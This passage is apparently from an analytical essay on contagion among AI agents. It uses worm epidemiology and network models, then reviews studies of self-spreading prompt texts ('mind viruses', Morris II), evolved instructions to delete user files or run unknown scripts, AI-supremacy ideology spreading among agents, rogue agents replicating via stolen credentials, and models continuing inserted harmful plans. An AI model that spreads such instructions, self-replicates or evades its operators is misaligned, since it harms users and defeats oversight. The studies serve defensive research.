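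Moore and colleagues give K as 7 per minute, which would mean a doubling time of about six seconds. The lower value fits their other measurements better. Each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, and 75,000 of the 4.3 billion addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so each copy would hit about 4.2 of them a minute. At either rate, the worm needed less than three minutes of unhindered growth.

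Suppose an administrator needs an hour to notice strange traffic, work out what it is and block it. In the early stage of Code Red, the number of infected machines would have grown sixfold in that time. Slammer would have finished spreading early in that hour. Many sites did start filtering Slammer within an hour, which was unusually easy because its packets were simple to recognise and little important traffic used the same port. The filters relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread. Somewhat faster administrators would not have changed this, so Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

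Slammer carried no destructive instructions. Most of the damage came from infected machines flooding their own networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists failures in Bank of America's cash machines and in the data-entry terminals of an emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington.

### How Slammer entered a nuclear plant

Slammer also got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where staff believed that a firewall protected the network, according to OODA Loop (2003). The firewall blocked the port that Slammer used. But according to a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC (2003), a consultant that supplied software to the plant's owner had a dedicated line into the owner's corporate network that bypassed the firewall. Slammer infected the consultant's server, then spread over the line to the corporate network and from there to the plant's.

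The plant's computers began to slow down in the morning. By 4:50 p.m. the safety parameter display had failed, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. the plant process computer had failed too, and it stayed down for just over six hours. Operators use the two systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, CBS News reported. The loss did not endanger anyone. The reactor had been offline for almost a year because of a hole in its lid, the control and protection functions kept working, and the display had an analogue backup.

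The problems at Davis-Besse had more to do with a lack of information than with Slammer's speed. The network was slow for hours before the display failed, so the engineers had far more time to react than most of the worm's victims. The NRC had warned plant operators in February 2002 about connections that bypass network protection, but the owner's IT staff dealt with the warning without telling the plant's computer engineers, who also did not know about Microsoft's patch. Slammer was easy to remove once the engineers knew the cause, because it existed only in memory and shutting down the server erased it. Staff installed the patch before reconnecting the server. The owner then began to document every external connection and put a firewall between the corporate network and the plant.

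### The argument against uniform software

All four worms depended on large numbers of machines running the same software. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley had warned in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997) that when computers all run the same program, a flaw in it leaves them all vulnerable, much as one disease can destroy a crop with little genetic variety. They proposed automatically varying each copy of a program in ways that don't affect users but break an attack written for another copy. In *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003), Geer and six other security specialists made the same case about Microsoft, arguing that its dominance exposed most of the world's computers to the same attacks.

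Common software lets a worm spread further because it gives the worm more machines to infect. By the formula for K, the worm also spreads faster, because each random attempt is more likely to hit one of those machines.

Software diversity has drawbacks, though. A firm that runs two kinds of database needs two sets of skills, tests and patches, and the engineers at Davis-Besse had already missed the patch for one. Two products also have two sets of flaws. A single worm is less likely to take down the whole population, but the firm can be easier to break into if an intruder needs only one way in.

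Software diversity also gives administrators little extra time. If half of Slammer's 75,000 victims had used a different database, each copy of the worm would have found new victims half as often. The doubling time would have risen to 17 seconds, and unhindered growth would have reached the other 37,500 machines in about 4.3 minutes instead of 2.3. That would have spared 37,500 machines but given administrators only two more minutes. Even fairly rare software is not safe, since Moore and colleagues estimate that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of just 20,000 machines in under an hour. A worm can also spread in several ways at once. Nimda, in September 2001, probably used at least five, including email, which many firewalls let through.

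Automatic variation avoids much of the cost, and operating systems have since widely adopted one form of it, loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. But it does not help against a design weakness that every copy shares. The Christmas Tree EXEC, for example, needed only a working mail system and users willing to run a program that displayed a Christmas greeting. Diversity is therefore better at limiting how many systems fail together than at keeping an infection out.

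### What carries over to agents

The consultant's line at Davis-Besse closely resembles the freight company's booking form in the earlier example, which let two firms' agents communicate without either firm knowing. In both cases somebody knows about the link, but the people who rely on the separation do not. A firm that checks only its official connections would miss such a link.

Like the computers that worms infected, agents from different firms may share weaknesses, because they may run on the same model and behave alike. Harmful instructions could also spread quickly among agents, though an agent takes far longer to read a message than Slammer took to send a packet. If the number of agents following a harmful instruction doubled every minute, it would grow from one to 10,000 in a little over 13 minutes. Staff who needed an hour to respond would be too late, as they were with Slammer.

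Worms and self-spreading text differ most in what makes a target vulnerable. Code Red and Slammer needed a specific software flaw, and a machine with the patch was immune to that attack. Text spreads only if an agent follows it, and the same instruction may work in one conversation and fail in the next. K would depend on the wording, the agent's task and whatever else the agent had just read, so an estimate from one population might be badly wrong for another. Of the four worms, the Christmas Tree EXEC is the closest to self-spreading text, because it spread only when a recipient chose to run it.

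The Christmas Tree EXEC sent out exact copies of itself, but an agent may reword what it passes on. Rewording can weaken an instruction, much as the news articles in Hammond and colleagues' report lost facts with each rewrite, but it can also help the instruction spread. Code Red's first version spread slowly until someone corrected the program, whereas agents that paraphrase produce new versions without anyone intending it, and other agents read the versions that get past filters. Administrators could block Slammer by its fixed size and port, but a reworded instruction has no fixed feature to block.

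Cleanup could also be harder with AI agents. Restarting a machine removed Code Red or Slammer, and patching it prevented reinfection. If a harmful instruction is in a shared order ledger, an agent that restarts may read it again, and no known patch makes a language model immune to persuasion.

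## What the mathematics says about joining two networks

Agents can recover, unlike the machines in the equation for Code Red's growth. A purchasing agent that picks up a harmful instruction may lose it when its task ends or when an engineer clears its memory, and the instruction survives only if it reaches another agent first. Epidemiologists measure this kind of spread with the *reproduction number*, the average number of new cases that one case causes in a population not yet affected. An outbreak can grow if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

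Connecting two populations can raise the reproduction number from below 1 to above 1. It can also form a group of agents large enough to do something that neither half could do alone, and it lets failures and overloads spread from one network to the other. Researchers have modeled all three effects, but mostly for diseases, animals and power grids.

### Outbreaks that survive only when joined

With two populations, one average is not enough, because a case at the retailer can cause new cases at the retailer, the supplier or both. The standard method, described in *Mathematical epidemiology*, is to put the averages into a *next-generation matrix*. Each entry is the average number of new cases that a single case in one group causes in the same group or another.

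For the two firms there are four entries. Let a be the number of new retailer cases that one retailer case causes, and d the number of new supplier cases that one supplier case causes. Let c be the number of supplier cases that one retailer case causes, and b the number of retailer cases that one supplier case causes. The reproduction number of the joined system is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which cases eventually multiply from one generation to the next:

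(a + d)/2 + √((a − d)²/4 + bc)

If both internal numbers are 0.8 and both cross numbers are 0.3, the joint number is 1.1. Starting from 100 cases at the retailer, the next generation has 80 cases there and 30 at the supplier, or 110 in total. The generation after that has 73 and 48, or 121 in total, and the tenth has about 259. Without the link, the tenth would have had about 11. Each firm could measure 0.8 in its own tests and correctly conclude that outbreaks die out within its own network, but that conclusion would not hold for the joined system.

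The result assumes that contacts between the firms add to the contacts within each firm. If an agent can read only a limited number of messages a day, messages from the other firm replace some of those from colleagues. The internal numbers might then fall to 0.5, which leaves the joint number at 0.8. The table compares several kinds of link. Its totals include the first 100 cases at the retailer and all the cases that follow from them, and assume that both populations are very large.

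| Link between the firms | Internal numbers | Retailer to supplier | Supplier to retailer | Joint number | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 500 |
| Contacts replace internal ones | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 500 |
| One-way contacts added | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1,250 |
| Lopsided contacts added | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 5,000 |
| Two-way contacts added | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | Keeps growing |

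If a and d are both below 1, the joint number exceeds 1 only when bc is greater than (1 − a)(1 − d). Because the cross numbers b and c are multiplied, a link that carries instructions in only one direction cannot sustain an outbreak that would otherwise die out. But the one-way link in the table still more than doubles the number of cases. An operator would also have to be sure that no instructions come back by another route, such as a ledger that both firms' agents read.

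The effect of joining two networks also depends on whether cases move between them or are copied. *Theory of infectious disease spillover at an ecological boundary* applies the same method to two populations with movement between them. An infected animal that leaves one side stops infecting others there, so its movement resembles the replaced contacts in the table. With constant rates of movement, the joint number in that model always lies between the numbers for the two sides. That result is not guaranteed for agents if the supplier copies an affected sales agent into the retailer's system and keeps the original running.

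The matrix describes only the early stage of an outbreak, while nearly every agent is still unaffected. It also treats each contact as an independent chance of passing something on, with a probability that stays constant. Both assumptions are doubtful for language models. An agent may dismiss a claim from one source but accept it after hearing it from a third, in which case the claim would die out if few agents held it at first and spread if many did. Finally, the matrix uses averages, although some agents in a firm deal with far more partners than others.

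### Where the links attach

*Epidemic spreading on interconnected networks* (Saumell-Mendiola, Serrano and Boguñá, 2012) replaced the averages with two networks in which some nodes have many more links than others. Nodes recover and can then catch the infection again, like an agent that restarts and rereads a harmful note. The infection could persist in the joined system even when neither network nor the cross links could sustain it alone. Simulations with a million nodes in each network confirmed this, though the threshold was slightly higher than the formula predicted because a newly infected node usually cannot infect the node it caught the infection from. The review *The structure and dynamics of multilayer networks* (2014) reports that several other methods give the same central result.

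The number of cross links needed depends heavily on which nodes have them. In the simulated networks, a node had ten internal links on average. If each network's own number is 0.8, the formula gives a threshold of about six cross links per node when they attach at random. About 2.4 per node are enough if nodes have cross links in proportion to their internal links. About one per node is enough if cross links are in proportion to the square of internal links, which gives the best-connected nodes an even larger share.

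Engineers connecting two firms would probably choose the last kind of arrangement without thinking of it as a risk. A dispatcher that assigns work to every purchasing agent is the obvious place to attach a supplier, since one integration then serves the whole firm. But where the links are placed may affect whether an outbreak starts more than how far it spreads. *SIR Epidemics in Interconnected Networks* (2023) cites work by Wang and Xiao in which the pattern of cross links had no significant effect on an epidemic's size.

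Dickison, Havlin and Stanley (2012), in *Epidemics on Interconnected Networks*, studied infections that leave nodes immune, as a new filter might. They found that a link sometimes makes little difference. If one network is much denser than the other and few links connect them, an infection can spread widely in the dense network but cause only small, isolated clusters in the sparse one. This "mixed phase" disappears once the average number of cross links per node exceeds

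(√(2AB − A²) − A)/2

where A and B are the average numbers of internal links in the sparse and the dense network. If A is 1.5 and B is 6, the limit is about 1.2. If the networks are equally dense, the limit is zero, and an infection treats the two as one network however few links there are.

Saumell-Mendiola and colleagues looked for a mixed phase and found none, but their result conflicts with that of Dickison and colleagues less than it seems to. When nodes can be infected repeatedly, a dense network that stays infected keeps spreading cases to the sparse one, so the sparse network always has some cases and counts as infected. Dickison and colleagues allow for such stray cases within their mixed phase. The operator of the sparse population mainly needs to know how many agents are affected at a time, and in a mixed phase that number is small. However, two firms that organise their agents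 with the same software probably have similarly dense networks, so they could not count on a mixed phase.

### An attempt to measure spread among language models

Researchers have barely begun to measure such numbers in agents. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) tested whether agents that judge one another's work pass on their preferences. Three agents each chose among five reasoning strategies, such as working step by step or citing evidence, according to a set of weights. In each round, an agent wrote two answers and another agent chose the better one. The winning strategy's weight then rose by 8% and the losing strategy's fell by 4%. After 20 rounds, Liu recorded in a matrix how far the weights had moved.

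The matrices do not support Liu's conclusion that preferences spread more readily in mixed populations, whose agents run on several models, than in homogeneous ones, whose agents all run on one. The largest eigenvalue for a mixed population of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude averaged 1.296 over four runs, but the value for a population of three DeepSeek agents was higher, at 1.391. The evidence for suppression in homogeneous populations comes from a different arrangement, a chain in which each agent judged the next, and Liu reports that measurement only for the DeepSeek agents.

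Neither eigenvalue is a reproduction number in the usual sense. Liu set each agent's influence on itself to 1, so any influence from the others raises the eigenvalue above 1. Liu acknowledges that without this self-influence the values are 0.296 and 0.391. An outbreak with either reproduction number would die out.

Much of what remains may be noise. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the eigenvalue was still about 1.19. The coin flips moved the weights by 0.169 on average, slightly more than the 0.149 for judges in the mixed population. Random drift counts as spread because the measure includes any movement of the weights, whether or not it is toward the judge's own preference. The chain result has the same problem. Liu multiplied the shifts along the chain and got 0.0055 in the first run, while three coin-flipping judges would give about 0.0048.

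One of Liu's results is harder to attribute to chance. When three agents judged by majority vote, the weights moved 69% less than with a single judge, averaged over four runs. If the judgments were random, a majority vote would be as random as a single judge's decision, so noise alone would not cause such a drop. But to fill in the matrix for two real firms, researchers would need to plant something specific, such as a harmful plan, and count how many agents adopt it and pass it on.

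### Groups that can grow only together

A reproduction number does not depend on how many cases there are, but in some populations members do better in larger groups. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now call such a benefit an *Allee effect*. If the effect is strong enough, the population has a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows. This is one reason some introduced species need a minimum number of founders.

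Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the idea to agents that work against their operators' wishes and try to add to their own number. Such agents might steal credentials and use them to run more agents, install a downloadable model on computers they have broken into, or recruit agents that are already running. If each of N agents tries alone, the population changes in each period by

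N(κq − μ)

where q is an attempt's chance of success, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds and μ is the fraction of agents lost to shutdowns, expired credentials and the like. Whether the population grows depends only on the sign of the bracket, so its size makes no difference.

If the agents instead work together on one attempt per period, and a success adds κ agents for every existing one, the change becomes

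N(κp(N) − μ)

where the chance of success, p(N), rises with the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka derive its form by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the work required, but also solves a fixed share of the cases that remain unsolved. If the work that a group can do is proportional to its size, then

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

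where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that somebody has tested, and β measures the gain from collaboration. The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which happens above a critical size of

N₀((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, when 20% would be needed to replace losses. β is 0.035, so doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only 2.4%. The critical size, at which the success rate reaches 20%, is still attainable at about 463 agents.

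Suppose the retailer's system and the supplier's system each contain 300 such agents. Each group loses 10% of its agents per period and grows by half after a success, so the break-even rate is still 20%. Alone, each group succeeds 18.8% of the time and shrinks by about two agents per period on average. If the groups find each other and pool their work, the 600 agents succeed 20.7% of the time and their number grows by about two per period on average. No agent has become more capable, and tests of either group alone would have shown it dying out.

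These results are averages, and the equation does not account for chance. In this example, the joined group is certain to lose 60 agents in the first period and has a 21% chance of gaining 300. There is about an even chance that its first three attempts all fail, which would leave 437 agents, below the critical size again. Two groups that barely cross the threshold by joining could easily shrink afterwards.

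The result depends on several assumptions, and small changes to them can reverse it. If larger groups are easier to notice and the loss rate rises from 10% to 10.4%, the combined group of 600 agents no longer grows. Crawley and Tanaka also calculate that if agents duplicate one another's efforts, so that useful work grows with the 0.72 power of group size instead of in proportion to it, the critical size rises from 463 to about 1,714. If coordination takes so much effort that very large groups get less done, growth is possible only between about 761 and 2,610 agents. In either case, two joined groups of 300 would be too small to grow.

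The assumption that a success adds agents in proportion to the existing group matters just as much. It suits a break-in that opens a large data centre to every agent at once. If each success yields one stolen credential that can run 50 agents, it adds at most 50 agents while losses keep rising with the population, so growth eventually stops. The equation also puts no limit on the supply of computers and credentials to take.

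Crawley and Tanaka hold the mix of agents constant as the population grows, so their model fits less well when two separate populations join. The retailer's and supplier's agents may use different tools and record their findings differently. If so, they would pool their work less well than 600 agents from one source, at least at first.

The published data leave β very uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values of β between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other figures from the main example, those values give a critical size from about 1,780 agents down to 88. The test did not involve starting new agents, and many other curves would fit three points equally well.

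Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a way to reason about the problem and do not claim that current agents are near a threshold. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16. They want laboratories to increase group sizes gradually in controlled environments and measure how success rates change. For separate firms, the same reasoning would mean testing the combined number of agents, since neither firm can tell from its own number whether the joined population is above the threshold.

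### Failures that pass back and forth

The spread and growth models assume that agents keep working, but connected systems can also fail together because each needs the other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this kind of failure, using the example of power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity. Each node in one network depends on one node in the other, and vice versa. A node stops working if the node it depends on fails or if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network.

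For the two firms, each purchasing agent would need stock data from one particular sales agent, and that sales agent would need the purchasing agent's order forecasts. If some purchasing agents fail, their partners at the supplier fail too. Losing those partners may cut other sales agents off from the supplier's main cluster, so these also stop, along with their partners at the retailer. This can cut off more purchasing agents, and the failures continue to pass between the firms until no more agents stop or none are left.

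Two networks that depend on each other collapse after fewer failures than a single network does. A single random network with an average of four links per node keeps a large connected cluster until about 75% of its nodes fail at random. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse after an initial failure of about 39%. For a large cluster to survive, the average number of links per node must stay above 1 in a single network and above about 2.46 in two dependent ones.

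The collapse is also more sudden. In a single network, the main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing. In the dependent networks with four links per node, 31% of the nodes still work at the critical point, and a slightly larger initial failure leaves essentially none. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes close to the critical point. The losses became small, then some networks settled and others fell apart. An operator who saw the failures slow down could not safely assume that the cascade was ending.

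In a single network, a few highly connected nodes, or hubs, help keep the network connected when other nodes fail at random. Hubs lose this value in this model because each one fails whenever its partner in the other network does, and that partner may have only one link of its own.

The model overstates the danger for most agents because it gives every node exactly one partner, no backup and no way to wait. A purchasing agent that cannot reach its usual sales agent may ask another, use yesterday's price or refer the order to an employee. The follow-up *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also covers networks that depend on each other only partially, which is closer to how two firms would normally connect. The original model fits best where agents on both sides have lost such fallbacks, for instance because the firms removed the old ordering system after the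 link had worked well for a year.

### Why some linking can reduce overloads

A link can also help, if it lets one network absorb load that the other cannot handle. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this with the sandpile model, a standard tool for cascades. Grains of load land on random nodes, each of which can hold a limited number. An overloaded node topples, sending one grain to each neighbour, and this can overload the neighbours in turn. A small fraction of the grains disappears on the way, so a cascade eventually stops.

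In one model of two connected networks, each network had 2,000 nodes. Every node had three internal links and, with probability p, one link to the other network. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of one network fell by about 70%, because the other network usually absorbed the excess load without returning much of it. Beyond 0.075 the chance rose again, partly because the additional links let in more overloads from the other network. In models of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, which have eight links between them, large cascades were also smaller when the grids were connected than when they were isolated.

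The benefit comes with more risk for the system as a whole. Small cascades became more frequent with every added link, and the largest cascades across both networks together grew. Most of that growth occurred because each new link raised the capacity of the nodes it joined, so the system carried more load. When Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal links with cross links, the largest system-wide cascades did not grow significantly. This resembles the calculation for spread, in which replacing contacts left the joint reproduction number at 0.8 and adding them raised it to 1.1. A firm that connects its agents to a supplier could therefore limit both large cascades and spread by removing some internal links, though few firms would think to do this.

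Two operators may also want different amounts of linking. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the smaller-capacity network did best with p at about 0.05 and the larger-capacity network with p at about 0.3. Cascades that spilled over from the larger-capacity network were also about 25% bigger on average than those that spilled over from the smaller-capacity one. No single value of p was best for both networks, which is a problem if, as Tomašev and colleagues argue, permeability depends on the choices of several operators.

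None of these values of p would carry over to agents, because in the sandpile model load only moves or disappears. Among agents, an overload can create new work, because an agent whose request for a quote times out may send it again and, if that fails, may try three other tools. The second network would then absorb less of the excess and send more of it back, so the best amount of linking would probably be lower than in the model, and for some pairs of systems it could be zero.

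## How instructions and ideas spread from agent to agent

Suppose a supplier's sales agent adds an instruction to its quotes to recommend one freight company and ask other agents to do the same. For the instruction to spread, a purchasing agent first has to read it in a message or record, then adopt it, meaning act on it. Because the agent's software usually clears the conversation when a task ends, the agent must also have stored the instruction in a memory file, the order ledger or somewhere else it will read again. Finally, it has to pass the instruction on in a form that works on the next reader. A failure at any step ends the *contagion*, the kind of spread in which those who adopt something pass it on.

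In 2024, researchers demonstrated attacks that spread from one AI system to another. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, presented Morris II, a text that made AI applications store it and send it to others. Agent Smith spread a doctored image through a simulated population of agents, and Prompt Infection did something similar with text. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, point out that these attacks relied on shared memory that saves whatever comes in, word for word. Because the software did the copying, the attacks didn't have to persuade agents to do it.

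### A coding team and a chain of brief meetings

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied agents that spread ideas by persuading one another in ordinary messages. They call an idea or goal a *mind virus* if agents that adopt it act in ways that spread it to other agents.

In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One agent's system prompt (its operator's standing instructions) gave it an ideology and a drive to spread it. That agent could only send direct messages, while the other five took tasks from a queue, shared files, messaged one another and kept memory files. At the end, the researchers told the five that their context was about to be wiped and gave them one last turn to write down what mattered to them. A language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which required clear advocacy of the ideology.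 This strict measure can miss cases. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 failed to write to its memory in the tests on AI welfare, apparently because it was not capable enough.

Two of the four ideologies, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The other two were the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. To find contagious wordings, the researchers had a language model rewrite a pool of candidate prompts over about nine generations and kept those that spread best.

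The benign ideologies spread more easily than AI supremacy. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale conservation and began writing software to translate whale calls. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Teams that adopted AI supremacy often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not, and wrote files meant to preserve the ideology. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In 1 of 20 trials, an agent went as far as sending commands to the cloud service that hosted it.

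In a second version, the infected agent could reach only one teammate, which could reach all the others. Adoption was low because that teammate usually failed to pass the ideology on. Much of the adoption in the fully connected team had therefore come from a single persistent sender. Such a sender can affect everyone it contacts, but an outbreak also requires the agents it infects to infect others.

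The researchers tested this in their other experiment, a chain of brief meetings. Two agents met for ten turns each, then the software wiped their conversation and left only their files. Newly infected agents then met fresh ones. Each agent had a file called SOUL.md, modelled on the popular agent software OpenClaw, that described its character and goals. The experiment's software inserted this file into the system prompt every time the agent started.

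For the chain, the researchers evolved new texts, selecting for those that spread over two meetings. Some carried ideologies, and others told agents to take one of four actions: create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly mark a user's code, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four instructions spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at rates that stayed fairly constant after the second meeting. Agents ran the installation script less reliably than they passed it on, since some inspected it first. A fifth text, meant to make agents leak secrets, never spread on Haiku.

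Whether the text spread further depended largely on where an agent stored it. Of the newly infected agents, 88% put it in SOUL.md, and they infected the other agent in 55% of their later meetings. The remaining 12% saved it in another file and infected the other agent in only 17% of their meetings. In most of the meetings where this second group failed to spread the text, the agent never raised the subject when it started again. Overall, the chance of infection was about 50% per meeting, so an infected agent would need to meet slightly more than two susceptible agents for the reproduction number to exceed 1. That estimate applies to texts evolved for these conditions, among agents that mostly had nothing else to do.

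Ideologies were harder to keep intact than actions. Each agent retold them in its own words and blended them with the helpful character described in its SOUL.md. In one chain, a text about American dominance became, after several meetings, a remark that agents depend on a particular kind of computer. The infection rate did not fall as the original message faded. The evolutionary search eventually found texts that included an instruction to copy them exactly, which kept their content stable. An operator who traces a strange habit back through several agents may therefore find that the source matches it exactly or barely resembles it.

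### What made agents resistant

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain. Even when the researchers planted a text in its SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku, although it had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team. So neither a model's general ability nor its resistance to one kind of content is a good predictor of whether it will resist another. The study came partly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers few models from each developer, and developers have since released stronger ones.

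Agents with coding tasks spread the texts less, mainly because infected agents focused on their work and failed to pass the text on. Agents with a blank SOUL.md were more susceptible than those with the default one. When the researchers told agents they had joined a social network, the agents trusted incoming messages less and infection dropped significantly.

The most effective defense was a short warning that the researchers added to SOUL.md. It described mind viruses and told agents to refuse any message that asked them both to do something and to pass the message on. None of the four action texts spread among agents with this warning, and some of these agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text from their files. The researchers then tried to evolve texts that could overcome the warning, but in 15 generations and more than 150 attempts against Haiku, no text got further than the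 first new agent.

This is strong evidence that the warning works against the kind of text the method produces, which contains an open request to be copied. The warning describes exactly that kind of request. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design a text to evade the warning, for instance by getting a model to ignore its system prompt.

The researchers also looked for contagion on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing a spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts from before mid-March 2026 and found roughly 2,000 that seemed to be attempts at contagion, written by about 400 authors. In the most prominent case, most of the messages came from seven accounts that posted in step with one another. A few other agents obeyed and reposted, but activity died down soon after the seven stopped. They found no clear case of lasting spread from agent to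 agent. Their own method also failed on a copy of such a network that they built, except for a moderately successful text on Gemini 3 Flash that relied partly on conventional malicious software.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited". Contagious texts take effort to produce and often fail on other models, and a warning stops them. In many systems, an attacker doesn't need contagion. Anyone who controls one agent in a team that shares a computer can already access that computer, and on an open social network it is easier to flood the site with posts. Contagion is more useful where an attacker can reach only a few agents directly. For example, a retailer might let outside suppliers contact its purchasing agents but not the agent that releases payments, so a harmful instruction would have to pass through several agents to reach the payment agent.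 Once the instruction had infected many agents, the retailer would have to reset nearly all of them at once, or any still infected could reinfect the others.

### Starting harmful behaviour and continuing it

In these experiments, the researchers planted the first infection. A team at Tencent asked how harmful behaviour could start and spread without an attacker, prompted by reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated on unauthorised message boards. Their paper, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), divides the process into mutation, contagion and recovery. Mutation happens when an agent with a legitimate task comes up with a prohibited strategy by itself, such as looking up restricted answers. Contagion happens when another agent receives the strategy and continues it. In the model, an agent recovers if it notices the problem and stops, or if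 an operator resets or isolates it.

Like repeated introductions of a species, rare mutations add up, so a large enough population will probably produce at least one. Training that only made mutations rarer would not lower the reproduction number. Here, that number depends on how many other agents an affected agent reaches before it recovers and how often they adopt the strategy.

Wu and colleagues measured something close to adoption in 20 scenarios, including a customer refund, a software release and the shutdown of a model. In each, the agent had two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that would do harm and a fourth that would resolve the problem safely. A Qwen model with weakened refusals first worked towards the harmful action, and the researchers stopped it just before the action took effect. They then presented this unfinished work to another model as that model's own history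 and told it to continue. For comparison, they also gave that model an ordinary task and, separately, a direct request for the harmful action. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action.

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inserted work history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
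| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Models that almost never started a harmful action often finished one that was already under way. The unsafe history also had more effect than a direct request on every model, although Qwen's five-point difference comes from only three scenarios where the outcomes differed and could easily be chance. A firm that tests its agents only with ordinary tasks and openly harmful requests could overestimate how well they would resist carrying on a harmful plan that someone else started.

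Results with shortened histories suggest why. GLM 5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it broke off mid-reasoning or mid-text. DeepSeek did no harm with any shortened history, but it never resolved a scenario safely either, and instead timed out or left the work unfinished. Wu and colleagues therefore don't count the absence of harm as recovery.

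The figures for ordinary tasks are weak evidence that agents rarely misbehave unprompted. Each model ran each scenario once, and zero cases in 20 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%. The inserted history is also an unusually strong form of exposure, because the models saw the harmful plan as their own earlier work. Another firm's agent would normally send a message, which the recipient would see as coming from outside. The test is closest to a handover, in which one agent takes over another's unfinished task and its full record.

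Wu and colleagues also tested whether agents that evaluators run separately can exchange information. In one widely available coding-agent system, two containers (isolated environments for running software) could pass data to each other under the default settings. The researchers supplied the network address and used no language model, so the test doesn't establish whether an agent would find the channel. They state that their results do not demonstrate an outbreak that spreads by itself across several agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues did show spread across several agents, but they used texts bred for that purpose. Neither study traces a chain of infections to a spontaneous deviation.

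### Influence without a request to pass it on

Ideas can also spread without any instruction to repeat them. In an experiment on hiring, *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave one agent on a panel a stereotypical bias for two rounds. The bias spread to the whole panel and persisted after the researchers removed the biased prompt. If a supplier's agents favour one freight company, the retailer's agents might therefore pick up that preference and keep it after the supplier is disconnected.

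Agents can extend this kind of influence just by reporting what others say. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found that one persuasive agent could sway many others that started with different beliefs, partly through agents that summarised or endorsed its messages. The paper recommends recording each message's original source as well as who delivered it. Otherwise, if five agents recommend a freight company, the retailer might mistake this for five independent opinions when all five had relied on one sales agent.

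*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can pass on a preference that their messages never mention. This kind of influence depends on associations that language models pick up in training. For example, telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to favour a certain three-digit number also makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers tried all thousand numbers to find the strongest associations. They then arranged six agents in a chain, told the first to love a strongly associated number and to spread that love, and let each agent write to the next. Afterwards they repeatedly asked every agent for its favourite animal, excluding the few conversations that had mentioned the animal.

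The effect reached the end of the chain but weakened on the way. Averaged over ten numbers associated with lions, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as the model did before any conversation, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. Conversations about random numbers also changed the answers, so the choice of number explains only part of this increase. Compared with random numbers, the associated numbers made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name the lion and the sixth about twice as likely. By the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

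The evidence that hidden influence can cause harm is weaker. In a chain of three agents, *Thought Virus* compared the effects of numbers associated with true and false answers on a test of common misconceptions. The choice of number changed average accuracy by 1 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but talking about either kind of number lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% with neutral instructions to between about 70% and 75% for every agent. The title of the paper's first version included "viral misalignment", while the later conference listing refers more modestly to spreading subliminal biases.

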